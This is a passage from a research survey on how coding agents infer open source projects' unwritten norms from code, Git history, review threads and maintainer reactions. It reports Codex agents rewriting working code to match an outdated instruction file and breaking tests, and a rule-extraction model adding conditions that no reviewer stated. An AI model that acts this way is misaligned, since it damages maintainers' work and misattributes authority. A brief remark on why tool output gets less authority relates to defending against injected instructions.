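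**Verification.** A model then assesses the candidate norm without access to the overall conclusion from the earlier steps, which might bias the assessment. Fixed rules determine from its findings whether to accept the norm, reject it or hold it for review. RepoNorm rejects a norm only if current code contradicts its central claim. If the claim holds but the scope is wrong, the norm is held for review. This stage allows one more revision of the norm, such as adding that "last" works only on inputs that can be read backwards.

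RepoNorm searches Git history only to check something specific about a candidate norm, and it limits the search. For the Jinja norm, it could check whether the behavior survived when developers moved the asynchronous versions of the filters, which let a program do other work while it waits, into the same file as the ordinary ones. The commit shows that it did. RepoNorm doesn't count the moved function and the commit that moved it as separate evidence. Old commits alone can't establish or refute a norm, since the project may have changed its practice.

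The accepted norms go into a folder of text pages organized by the files they govern. For example, an agent adding a filter that picks the longest word in a list would open the page for the filters file and learn to return "undefined" for an empty list. The page also links to the code that supports the norm, so the agent or a person can check it.

Only Jinja's maintainers could confirm that they would object to a filter that did something else. RepoNorm has a web interface where maintainers can accept or reject norms held for review, but He and colleagues did not use it in their tests.

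### How many of the norms are right

He et al. tested RepoNorm on 14 versions of six Python projects and produced one package of norms for each version. They measured precision, the share of inferred norms that are correct, and coverage, the share of known norms that the system found. With help from models, the researchers had identified 160 known norms relevant to 121 coding tasks. They evaluated both the default packages and larger ones, which added many uncertain candidates that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had reviewed and accepted.

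| | Default packages | After automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in all 14 packages | 1,990 | 6,277 |
| Precision | 86.00% (258 of 300 sampled) | 75.17% (451 of 600 sampled) |
| Fully covered norms | 21.88% (35 of 160) | 52.50% (84 of 160) |
| Fully or partly covered norms | 39.38% (63 of 160) | 78.13% (125 of 160) |

By default, RepoNorm's entries are mostly correct, but they miss most of what the tasks require. Its packages average about 142 entries, so it evidently finds many correct norms that none of these tasks needed. The automated review more than doubled full coverage but, judging by the sampled precision, also raised the average number of faulty entries per package from about 20 to about 111.

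Which version is better depends on how its mistakes affect the agent's work. If a norm is missing, the agent is no worse off than without the package. A false norm that leads it to write an unnecessary test takes up a minute or two of a reviewer's time, but one that leads it to rewrite working code could ruin the contribution. An agent could reasonably use the larger package as a list of things to check and the smaller one as a guide to what to do.

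An entry marked incorrect may still be useful, because the researchers counted an entry as correct only if every field was accurate. GPT-6 Astra made these judgments. Two people independently rechecked 140 entries and agreed with each other on 126, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 114 of those. The model's error rate makes the exact precision uncertain, but that rate would have to differ considerably between the two versions to explain the whole 11-point gap.

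### Cost and aging

Preparing a package took 9.18 minutes on average and used about ten million tokens, roughly what agents without a package used on ten coding tasks. That is a lot for fixing one bug, but little for a project whose contributors all share the package. Agents with a package also used 33.65% more tokens and 25.33% more time on the coding tasks themselves than agents without one, presumably because they read the norms and did the extra work they required. They complied with more of the projects' norms.

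The six projects were small, with about 3,000 to 58,000 lines of text, and RepoNorm can currently analyze only Python code. In a larger project, its fixed limits on how much it inspects could cause it to miss norms and counterexamples. The researchers didn't test the steps separately, so it is unclear how much searching for counterexamples or using history contributes.

Packages also go out of date as the code changes, and updating them is not yet efficient. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested the effect of outdated guidance by building 40 small Python projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. Agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match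 the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The harness presents AGENTS.md as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less authority so that text hidden in a file can't take control of them. If that is right, copying inferred norms into AGENTS.md would give them more authority than the code they came from, even after that code had changed.

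When documentation and code disagreed, agents followed the code in 4.2% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the code in such cases, raised that share to 91.4%. But the documentation in the experiment was always outdated. In a project that has just decided to replace its old convention, the documentation is correct while most of the code still follows the old convention, so the same sentence would make agents continue the old practice. When Zhu and colleagues tested a new written rule that was meant to override all the existing code, agents followed the rule in 59 of 60 runs.

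An agent that looks only at the current files can't distinguish these two situations. It often could with Git history, which records when somebody wrote the rule and when the code last changed. A rule newer than the code probably describes a plan. If the code changed throughout after the rule was written, the rule is probably out of date. Neither study tested whether agents can use the dates this way.

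### Learning from past changes

In *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries to learn directly from a project's history. It attempts a task that developers have already completed, without seeing their solution, then compares its patch with the one the project accepted and writes down what it should do differently. These notes focus on what the agent would have got wrong, whereas a summary of the code would include much that it already does correctly.

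The test covered only seven tasks in one private project, which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attempted after learning from 24 earlier commits. In the most successful of four setups, the overlap between the files it changed and those the developers changed rose from 61% to 80%. Its patches were 69% longer than the developers', compared with 159% without the lessons. The lessons did not improve its code style. In the one setup with a detailed breakdown, models acting as judges chose the style of the agent without the lessons slightly more often.

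The method also treats the accepted patch as the right answer, but maintainers might have been equally happy with a different one. Some of the differences the agent records will therefore reflect one developer's choices rather than the project's norms.

*CommitDistill* (Chukkapalli, Avula et al., 2026) made more general use of projects' Git history, extracting reusable knowledge from it and supplying this to a model for 200 past bug fixes. Two other models judged the results, and their ratings showed no statistically detectable improvement over working without that knowledge. The test concerned bug fixes in general, so history may still help with norms, particularly when an agent has a specific question, as in RepoNorm.

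### What code cannot reveal

Even a perfect analysis of the code would miss some norms, because the same code can result from very different intentions. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests on three small programs whose code did not enforce the intended behavior. A written description helped the agent, which could not have inferred the intention from the code. A description that only restated what a 423-line file already showed made no difference.

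Some norms concern how people contribute, which the finished code barely records. The 160 norms in the RepoNorm test fall into 11 categories, including tests, documentation, style, dependencies and runtime behavior. None of the categories covers conduct, timing, the size of a change or who should do the work. A system could therefore reach full coverage on the test and still break the norms at the center of the matplotlib and Node.js disputes.

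An agent can learn a little from Git history about how large a change should be. It can see the size of earlier merged changes, but not which changes maintainers rejected or reduced. If maintainers merged the DataFusion pull request that was shortened because of Andrew Lamb's review, the history would show a small change and no sign that anyone had objected to a larger one.

Norms about timing and conduct leave even fewer traces. CPython's advice to wait a month before sending a reminder has no effect on the code, and Git doesn't store the comments that show how people treat each other. Commits do have dates, so an agent might notice that a project merges only bug fixes in the weeks before a release. But it would not learn whether a feature proposed during those weeks is unwelcome or will just get a slower response.

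History is also a poor guide to who should do a task. It shows who made each change, but usually not why that person did the work. A newcomer may have fixed a simple bug because the maintainers had reserved it for newcomers or because nobody else got around to it. A project's history from before agents existed consists almost entirely of human work, so an agent can't infer from it whether the maintainers would accept an agent's work.

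## Inferring norms from past review threads

A review thread often records information missing from the finished code. It ties a request to particular lines, and may also contain the reason for the request, the author's objections and the revision that ended the discussion. Threads help only where someone wrote a comment, and maintainers close many pull requests without one.

### What reviewers explain

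Some review comments point directly to a convention. When an agent changed the documentation of the Phoenix project, a reviewer said that "the more common pattern" for batch evaluations was a different function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* searched 92,042 comments that people left on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the search mainly recognized names that reviewers had written as code, file paths or links.

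Many review comments give no reason. In *Explaining Explanations*, Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) read the opening comments of 793 review threads from five open source projects run by Google. They had selected comments likely to be useful, judging mainly by whether the code's author resolved them or changed the code afterwards. Of these, 42% contained a suggestion without a reason, 38% contained both, 10% contained only a reason and 10% contained neither. Google tells reviewers in its review guide to explain their comments, so reasons may be rarer in other projects. When reviewers did explain, they most often described a problem with the code (40%) or a benefit of their suggestion (25%). Only about 10% of the explanations cited a rule or principle.

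Sometimes a reviewer states a norm only when the code's author questions a comment. In one thread from the browser project Chromium, a reviewer wanted a variable declared in a particular place so that the programming language would know about it. This read like a tip about one line. When the author questioned whether it was necessary, the reviewer replied that the project always declares such variables.

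Reviewers write for the code's author, not for someone compiling a list of norms. A single comment may cover speed, code structure and consistent naming, and the reason for one of its requests may be in another pull request. Reviewers also make suggestions that the project later rejects. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these difficulties with a bug in Django, a popular web framework.

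### A bug that took Django a decade to fix

Django can build web forms with menus of choices from a database, and developers can filter those choices. If the filter involved a related table, the same choice could appear several times. Wesseling reported the bug and supplied a patch in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*. Django's developers committed a fix that called distinct(), which makes the database return each row only once.

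The fix passed the tests but broke some websites. urandom pointed out in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that a database can't remove duplicates if it can't compare the values. PostgreSQL can't compare values in its column type for geometric points, so queries involving such a column failed with an error. The developers reverted the fix.

Over the following years, Wesseling and several maintainers discussed alternatives under the original report, including removing the duplicates in Python after the query and having the database compare only each row's unique ID. A maintainer objected that a proposed patch had no test for the earlier failure, and Wesseling replied that the failure was hard to test. About a decade after the reversal, reviewers of a new pull request compared distinct(), the Python method dict.fromkeys(), and Exists(). Django adopted Exists(),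 which checks whether a matching row exists without adding duplicates to the results.

Yu and colleagues gave the same bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent chose distinct() and passed every test in the benchmark, because the reason for avoiding distinct() was in the project's discussions and not in its tests.

An agent would also need an accurate summary of those discussions. Yu and colleagues describe distinct() as failing with PostgreSQL, but the original report concerns only columns whose values the database can't compare. An agent that learned to avoid distinct() with PostgreSQL would give up a useful function on tables where it works.

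Even a perfect summary of the final review would have missed a performance problem reported after the review ended. In *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*, Achtemichuk reported that the new query took about 25 seconds on a MySQL 5.7 database with more than three million users. A maintainer wrote on Django's mailing list that the problem did not occur on MySQL 8.0.23, and closed the report. Achtemichuk went back to the older Django code until a planned move to PostgreSQL. Exists() may therefore be a poor choice for some large databases on older versions of MySQL.

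### How DesignHunter takes threads apart

DesignHunter, the system built by Yu and colleagues, breaks threads into single suggestions and then combines related suggestions from different threads.

It first divides each thread into windows of six comments, because threads can contain hundreds and models tend to overlook details in the middle of long texts. For each window, a model identifies the problems under discussion and discards purely procedural requests, such as "please rebase" (update the branch to the latest version of the project). It then writes down each remaining suggestion with any reason the participants gave, and checks that both come from the comments. The model also receives the preceding window, but only as background.

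DesignHunter discards procedural requests, which removes noise but presumably also removes some norms about how people should contribute. It also excludes simple style rules. It is therefore suited to questions such as how Django should remove duplicates, not how large a pull request can be.

DesignHunter next checks whether the author took the advice. It finds the lines the reviewer commented on and compares them in the first and final versions of the patch. If those lines did not change, it treats the suggestion as not adopted. If they did, a model judges whether the old code went against the suggestion and the new code follows it.

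This check will miss advice that the author followed somewhere else, such as a comment on a function that led to a new test in another file. It also can't distinguish a norm from a reviewer's personal preference, since an author who wants their change merged may comply with either.

DesignHunter keeps rejected suggestions as background, so an agent can learn, for example, that someone considered distinct() and why the project rejected it. For each adopted suggestion, the model writes the condition under which it applies. Reviewers often don't state this condition, so the model may have to infer it from a single change.

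To find related suggestions, DesignHunter calculates a similarity score for each pair:

s = 0.8 × similarity in meaning + 0.2 × closeness in the review record

DesignHunter scores closeness as 1.0 for suggestions from the same thread, 0.7 for the same review and 0.3 for the same pull request, with small bonuses for the same file or a similar date. It groups suggestions when their combined score for closeness and similarity in meaning is at least 0.6. Without the bonuses, two suggestions from one thread need a similarity in meaning of 0.5, while two from different pull requests need 0.75. When DesignHunter compares meanings, it gives the problem four times as much weight as the proposed solution, so competing solutions to the same problem can end up in the same group.

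Finally, a model goes through the groups from smallest to largest and either merges their contents or keeps them apart. Yu and colleagues call the result a design constraint. It consists of a problem and one or more options, each with a reason, a condition, sample code and links to the original suggestions. In the Django case, the problem would be how to avoid duplicate choices, and the three methods would be the options. RepoNorm's format of rule, scope, condition and exception has no obvious place for a comparison of options.

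Yu and colleagues used DesignHunter to extract 10,885 constraints from pull requests in six projects. Two experienced developers checked a random sample of 374 and judged 90.4% valid, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). This supports the method's precision, but it doesn't measure how many norms DesignHunter missed or whether the projects' current maintainers would enforce the ones it found. A valid constraint can also be irrelevant to a given task. For SWE-Shield, a benchmark built on these constraints, annotators kept only 1,787 of the 2,458 proposed matches between a constraint and an issue.

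### Keeping only the comments a model would miss

Ten thousand constraints are too many to put in an agent's instructions, and a capable model would follow many of them anyway. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) describe Kleene, a system that tries to keep only what a model doesn't already know. They built it at GA technologies, a Japanese real estate technology company, where developers run it on their own changes before opening a pull request. The evidence therefore comes from private projects, but the same method could work with an open source project's review history.

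Kleene first uses a model to discard threads that seem too specific or not valuable enough. It then tests whether a model can reproduce the reviewer's comment in each remaining thread. Kleene restores the code to the version the reviewer saw, hides the comment and has a model review the same change without access to the project's history or other sources. The model gets up to three attempts, and another model judges whether any of its comments describes the same issue as the reviewer's. If one does, Kleene drops the thread because a rule would add little. Otherwise, it drafts a rule from the thread. In 627 of the 974 recorded tests, no attempt matched the reviewer's comment.

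The test is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it only shows that the model would not have made the comment. That could be because the comment reflects a project norm, or because it reflects one reviewer's odd preference or mistake. The earlier filtering may remove some of these preferences and mistakes, but it also depends on a model's judgment. The results will change as models improve, and the 974 tests used three different model variants.

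Before deploying a rule, Kleene checks that a model given the rule comments on the original change and on an artificial example based on the rule's text. If the model misses the original problem, Kleene makes the rule more specific, and if it misses the artificial example, Kleene makes the rule more general. Neither check includes a change the model should not comment on, so Kleene can approve a rule that is too broad.

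### What happened to the rules

Over 65 days in the summer of 2026, developers ran Kleene 942 times. In each run, one of its reviewers could see when each of the project's rules was supposed to apply, and opened those that looked relevant. Asada and colleagues followed the 464 rules that had at least one opportunity to be useful, meaning that this reviewer ran in their project while they were deployed:

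- For 259 rules (55.8%), Kleene named the rule as the basis for at least one comment.
- For 195 rules (42.0%), at least one such comment was not withheld. Kleene withholds comments that it decides are not worth showing to the developer.
- For 94 rules (20.3%), at least one of those comments had a recorded code change.

The remaining 205 rules may have been useless, or they may have covered situations that never came up. Nobody can tell, because Kleene did not record which rules its reviewer opened and found inapplicable. Asada and colleagues calculated that about 130 rules would have gone unnamed even if Kleene had named rules at random within each project.

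A code change doesn't show that a developer agreed with the comment, because Kleene can make the repair itself in one of its modes. However, 77 of the 94 rules had at least one change in the mode where developers make the decisions. The rules also reached new people. Asada and colleagues linked 180 pairs, each made up of an original thread and a later comment with a code change. In 122 pairs, the later account belonged to someone who had not taken part in the original review.

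Asada and colleagues tried to use properties such as a rule's length and whether it contained an example to predict which rules were worth keeping. Keeping the best-scoring half of the rules would have preserved 53.8% of those that later produced a comment that was not withheld, compared with 49.2% for a random half. The uncertainty interval for that difference includes zero.

Kleene can name a rule without asking for anything, so how often it names a rule is not a good guide either. One rule was to combine repeated code into a shared definition. In a later comment, Kleene said the rule applied but requested no change, because the developers had already noted the duplication and opened an issue about it. That seems like good judgment, but a simple count would treat the comment the same as a demand to rewrite the code.

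### Conditions that no reviewer stated

Asada and colleagues also compared 12 rules with the threads they came from. Later comments had cited 56 different clauses from these rules as reasons. Only 2 of the clauses were explicit in a source thread. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and nobody could find a corresponding passage for the other 16.

In one thread, a reviewer suggested that an API description set a minimum and a maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The extracted rule kept this advice and added that without a maximum, the work for each item could slow the system down or leave it open to attack. Two months later, a developer added an error notification inside a loop. The original reviewer had written nothing about notifications or loops, but Kleene cited the added reason and objected that the notification was "exactly this per-element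 external call". According to the record, the code was then changed.

The added reason was sensible, and the later comment may well have improved the code. But anyone who traced the comment back to the thread would find a reviewer's request there and could easily conclude that the reviewer had also asked for the rest. The main danger in extracting norms from reviews is that a model can invent a condition, and the link to the thread then gives it a reviewer's authority. An outsider's agent might insist on such a condition to the maintainers who supposedly set it. The condition also looks better established each time a later comment cites it.

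Asada and colleagues chose rules that had produced both shown and withheld comments, so the 2 and 16 are not rates for all of Kleene's rules. A model divided the rules into clauses and classified them. One author checked the classification for each rule and found it supported for 11 of the 12. Reviewers may also have held some of the missing views without writing them in the thread.

To find out what the rewriting contributed, Asada and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 no project knowledge, the unedited thread or the extracted rule, then tested it on 20 code changes built around five rules. Ten of the code changes contained a problem the model was supposed to report. In the other ten, the rule's trigger was absent or its exception applied, so the model was not supposed to demand what the rule normally requires.

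| Given to the model | Problem fully reported | Unwanted demand, trigger absent | Unwanted demand, exception applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unedited thread | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Extracted rule | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The model reported problems more often with the rule than with the thread, by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 40, so the test can't establish that rewriting threads as rules helps. The model missed two cases with the thread, and in both it described the underlying problem but left out a detail that the scoring required. The researchers also had the rules in front of them when they wrote the cases, which may have favored the rules.

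Another problem with the last column is that Asada and colleagues could not confirm from the code that the exception was right in two of the five exception cases. Those two cases measure whether the model follows the rule's boundary, even if no reviewer intended that boundary.

The thread's advantage over no knowledge is clearer, at 50 points with an interval from 10 to 90. In one thread, a reviewer asked a colleague in a single sentence to spell out "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it. Given only that, the model objected to the names "bk" and "phone_num" in new code. If a model can generalize this well by itself, a project could store the threads and let the agent read the relevant ones. But the agent would still have to find them, and short rules with clear triggers are easier to search than years of conversation.

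### Tracing rules to comments

Projects that do want written rules can at least record where each one came from. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a system at Microsoft in which engineers turn accepted review comments into rules in a shared instruction file. Every later session loads the file, and the agent checks its work against a list based on the rules before submitting it. One rule looks like this, in slightly simplified form:

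- **Scope:** new components that send web requests to internal services.
- **Constraint:** add the component to the list that the security policy allows.
- **Rationale:** prevent the policy check from failing when the software runs.
- **Trigger origin:** a human reviewer.
- **Traced to:** a review comment about a missing entry in the list.

The full format also gives each rule an ID, a category, a date and a matching item in the agent's checklist. It has no separate field for exceptions, and the team soon needed to make an exception. One rule required automatic cleanup of a broad class of objects after use, but another forbade it for certain web clients that a shared factory manages. The team resolved the contradiction by narrowing the general rule.

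The origin field matters. Aggarwal and Ghalaty write in their summary that all the rules came from real review feedback, but their breakdown attributes only 7 of the 18 behavioral rules to human reviewers. Four came from automated review tools, four from the agent's own analysis and three from errors in running software. These can all be good sources of rules, but a rule from a review bot is weak evidence of what the team expects.

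None of the nine tracked mistakes recurred after the team added the rules. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was no comparison group and the deployment covered only 11 sessions over four weeks. The count of 74 opportunities to repeat a mistake includes every later session for each rule, whether or not the work gave the agent a chance to make that mistake.

Linking a rule to a comment is also not enough. Kleene had recorded source threads for the 12 rules that Asada and colleagues examined, but most of the cited clauses went beyond those threads. It would be safer to link each clause to the words that support it and mark everything else as the model's addition. An agent could then treat the quoted request as evidence of what a reviewer wanted, and check the additions against the code or ask a maintainer about them. The record should also show whether the commenter was a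 maintainer and whether anyone disagreed, since an accurately quoted comment may still express only one person's preference.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty warn that an incorrect rule would amplify errors, because every session loads it as an authoritative instruction. Their policy of refining rules but rarely removing them adds to this risk, since agents usually follow even outdated instructions, as Xu and Wu found.

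## Inferring norms from how maintainers react

Maintainers merge pull requests, close them, ask for changes, add labels or leave them waiting. An agent can treat these reactions as evidence of what they expect, even in the many threads that have no comments. But each reaction has several possible causes, so the agent has to decide how much weight to give it.

People learn norms from reactions too. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops paper on the street. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist once someone had broken it, and more likely again if a bystander then objected. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions, meaning signs of approval or disapproval, show everyone who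 hears of them what is normative. An agent can therefore learn from a pull request that a maintainer publicly closed last year, even if the agent had nothing to do with it.

### What each reaction can mean

A request for changes is usually the most informative reaction, because the reviewer says what would make the pull request acceptable. A merge shows only that someone accepted the final version. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot pull request to an interface component library. A reviewer added corrective commits to the pull request and then merged it. An agent that saw only the original patch and the merge would wrongly conclude that the original was good enough.

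Maintainers sometimes close a pull request but still accept its changes. Legay, Decan and Mens (2018) point out in *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* that the maintainers of homebrew-core, which holds installation recipes for the Homebrew package manager, close most pull requests and add the changes they want by another route. The maintainers of the web toolkit Angular also integrate some pull requests that GitHub shows as closed, but Angular's labels show which ones.

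Some closures don't come from maintainers. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's rejections, apparently because Devin withdraws pull requests after a week of inactivity. A few others were experiments that nobody meant to merge.

Maintainers may delay a pull request as a soft rejection, to avoid alienating the contributor. Legay and colleagues found that the longer a pull request stayed open, the more likely maintainers were to reject it. Rejection became more likely than acceptance after 28 days in Ansible and 25 in Kubernetes, but after only 5 in Rails. An agent should therefore compare a delay with what is usual in that project.

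Maintainers so often reject pull requests without comment that an agent can infer little from silence alone. In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no explicit feedback. The share was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so maintainers don't reserve silence for agents. Often nobody had judged the work at all. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, 38% of 600 rejected agent pull requests closed without meaningful human review.

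Labels are easy to search, but they vary in how much they explain. A label such as "needs tests" identifies what is missing. One project owner in the Nakashima sample used a custom "SLOP" label to shame contributors. That label shows disapproval but not which expectation the pull request failed to meet.

### How Bayesian norm learning works

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built a learner that gives each candidate norm a probability and revises that probability after observing how others act. They tested it in a simulated world where agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier.

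The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate norms. A prohibition consists of an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a spot with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner agent that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

The learner assumes that all the other agents know the norms and follow them while pursuing their own interests. If an agent walks past apples it could have eaten, a norm may have stopped it. The assumption saves the learner from working out what each agent believes, but Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that it can be false, since other agents may also be unsure of the norms.

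After each observation, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(norm | action) = P(action | norm) × P(norm) / P(action)

To estimate P(action | norm), the learner plans what an agent would do if the norm were in force, and assigns higher probability to actions that serve that agent better. Checking every combination of 68 norms would take far too long, so the learner updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one. It can then follow every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold, or repeatedly draw a random set of norms according to their probabilities and follow each set for a while.

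In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the norms, whereas earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions of steps. But its precision was only 32%, meaning it inferred roughly two false norms for every true one. Precision fell as the learner watched for longer. It was 47% a quarter of the way through, when the learner had found 25% of the norms.

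Some of the false norms concerned situations that never arose. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved around while it was very dirty, and the learner inferred that moving around at such times was forbidden. A coding agent could similarly infer that a project forbids new dependencies when its recent fixes just didn't need any. Other false norms overlapped with true ones, because the learner updated each norm separately and could not account for one norm already explaining the evidence for another.

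The learner also tended to miss a real norm that was hard to obey. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples but often failed to catch up with them, and the learner's confidence in this obligation averaged only 0.4. Similarly, if contributors to a project often forget to update the changelog, an agent could infer that the project doesn't require it.

In another experiment, three learners had no experienced agents to copy but still converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. The same could happen in projects where agents write many of the pull requests, because an agent that assumes other contributors know the norms may be copying other agents' guesses.

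None of these experiments included sanctions. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes a game in which every player finds out whenever someone is sanctioned. In a software project, an agent can see both what contributors do and how maintainers respond. Oldenburg and Tan expect that their framework could treat sanctions both as evidence that a norm exists and as a motive to comply with it.

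### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a project has the norm "open an issue before a pull request". In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that the norm exists and looks at past pull requests that had no issue. The maintainers never explain why they close a pull request. If the norm exists, they close a pull request that has no issue with probability 0.9 and merge it with probability 0.1. If it doesn't, both probabilities are 0.5.

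The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the norm holds divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(reaction | norm) / P(reaction | no norm)

The agent starts with odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Each silent closure multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each merge multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|
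| None | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One silent closure | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Two silent closures | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Three silent closures | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Three silent closures and one merge | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The single merge almost cancels the three closures, because the agent assumed that maintainers with this norm would rarely make an exception.

Now suppose the agent starts again from a probability of 0.2 at a project whose maintainers often explain themselves, and finds one closure with the comment "open an issue first". It assumes that such a closure has probability 0.6 if the norm holds and 0.02 if it doesn't. The odds rise by a factor of 30, to 7.5, and the probability rises to about 0.88, which is higher than it was after three silent closures.

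These results depend on the assumed probabilities, particularly those for silence. If the norm holds, the second project's maintainers might close 90% of such pull requests, 60% with this explanation and 30% silently. Without the norm, they might close 50%, 2% with this explanation and 48% silently. A silent closure would then be evidence against the norm, and three of them would lower its probability from 0.2 to about 0.06. An agent that does not know how often the maintainers explain themselves can't tell whether silence is evidence for or against the norm.

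The calculation also treats the three closures as independent. If one maintainer closed all three while clearing a backlog, they should count as little more than one closure, and the probability would be near 0.31. The result depends on the initial probability too. If that were 0.05, three silent closures would raise it only to 0.23, though the explained closure would still raise it to 0.61.

### Pull requests flagged as slop

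In projects that receive many unwanted pull requests, it is hard to justify treating a closure without comment as evidence for a particular norm. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in their titles or labels. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. Maintainers had added nearly all of these terms.

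Only 11 of the pull requests (0.6%) were merged. Of those that maintainers or others closed without merging, half were closed within about six and a half hours. Authors disclosed their use of AI at the start in 13.9% of cases, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. Two-thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue.

Linking to an issue did not save these pull requests, so an agent that looked only at the ones without an issue could mistake a general rejection of slop for a norm about issues. If maintainers close 98% of such pull requests whether or not they have the norm, the two probabilities are equal, and three silent closures leave the agent's estimate at 0.2. Because the study includes only pull requests that somebody had flagged, it can't show the real probabilities or whether disclosing AI use improves a pull request's chances.

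Raskin and colleagues list 439 closed or flagged pull requests for which maintainers gave no reason, about a quarter of the 1,779 that were still available when they read them. That is the largest single category but not a majority, although they conclude that maintainers gave no reason for most of the closures and flags. Of the 439, 339 came from two repositories: Transformers, a machine learning library, and Click, a library for building command-line tools. In the other 74 repositories, about a tenth of the pull requests had no stated reason.

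Silence therefore means different things in different repositories. At Click or Transformers, an agent should expect silence and infer almost nothing from it. Raskin and colleagues suggest it may reflect fatigue, but it could also reflect a policy of not answering or a conversation held elsewhere. In most of the other repositories, the agent can probably find stated reasons if it looks.

Some of those reasons are useful. Maintainers cited the project's AI policy in 141 cases and its contribution guidelines in 88. Another 46 pull requests were speculative, a category that includes features nobody had discussed beforehand. These are the closest evidence for a norm of opening an issue first. In 117 cases, however, the only reason was that the work looked AI-generated. Raskin and colleagues caution that maintainers may have decided by intuition and then given a more acceptable reason.

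### Workload, reputation and taste

A busy maintainer may close a pull request that they would have helped to improve in a quieter month. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used earlier data from 294 widely used repositories to estimate what merge rates would have been in 2025 without the spread of AI-assisted contributions. People who contributed only once had a merge rate 18.18% below that estimate. An agent comparing merges from 2024 with closures from 2025 might infer that a project had adopted a new norm when its maintainers had less time for each newcomer. The agent could also mistake a new rule for a lack of time, since some projects did adopt new rules that year.

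Reputation affects merges even more directly. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects and found that the most important factor in the decision was whether the same person had submitted the pull request and decided on it. The same person did both in 43.6% of the merged or closed pull requests studied. When maintainers merge their own work without an issue, that doesn't show whether they expect strangers to open one. If such a merge is equally likely with and without the norm, the probability in the example stays at 0.59 instead of falling to 0.23.

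Experienced contributors also fare better. Legay and colleagues found that Ansible's acceptance rate rose from 54.2% to 80.0% over contributors' first 50 pull requests. They may have learned the norms, earned the maintainers' trust, or both. Contributors whose work kept getting rejected were also less likely to stay long enough to be counted in the later pull requests. An agent working for an outsider should give the most weight to how maintainers treated other outsiders.

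One reviewer's taste can also look like a norm if that person handles most of the pull requests, so an agent should count how many maintainers reacted the same way as well as how many pull requests drew that reaction.

### Learning from a user's correction

Users of coding agents also react to the agents' work, and they usually say what they want. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's correction into a lasting rule and, where possible, an automatic check, without retraining the model.

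One example from TellOnce is "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." TellOnce first decides whether the message contains a lasting correction or only an instruction for the current task. It then uses the recent conversation to work out what the user meant, but every requirement must be based on the user's own words. The resulting rule records the behavior, scope, conditions and exceptions. TellOnce compares it with existing rules before adding or revising anything.

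A model then writes a check that states what evidence to inspect and what counts as a violation. For the workaround rule, the check compares the file before and after the edit. Rewording the comment is fine, but removing the reason while keeping the workaround is a violation. Before activating a check, TellOnce tests it on examples that follow the rule, examples that break it and examples the rule doesn't apply to. If no reliable check is possible, TellOnce keeps a clear rule as guidance and leaves an ambiguous one inactive.

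During later tasks, TellOnce selects the relevant rules, shows them to the agent and runs the checks. It can block an action before the agent takes it, or send work back for revision up to three times per user request.

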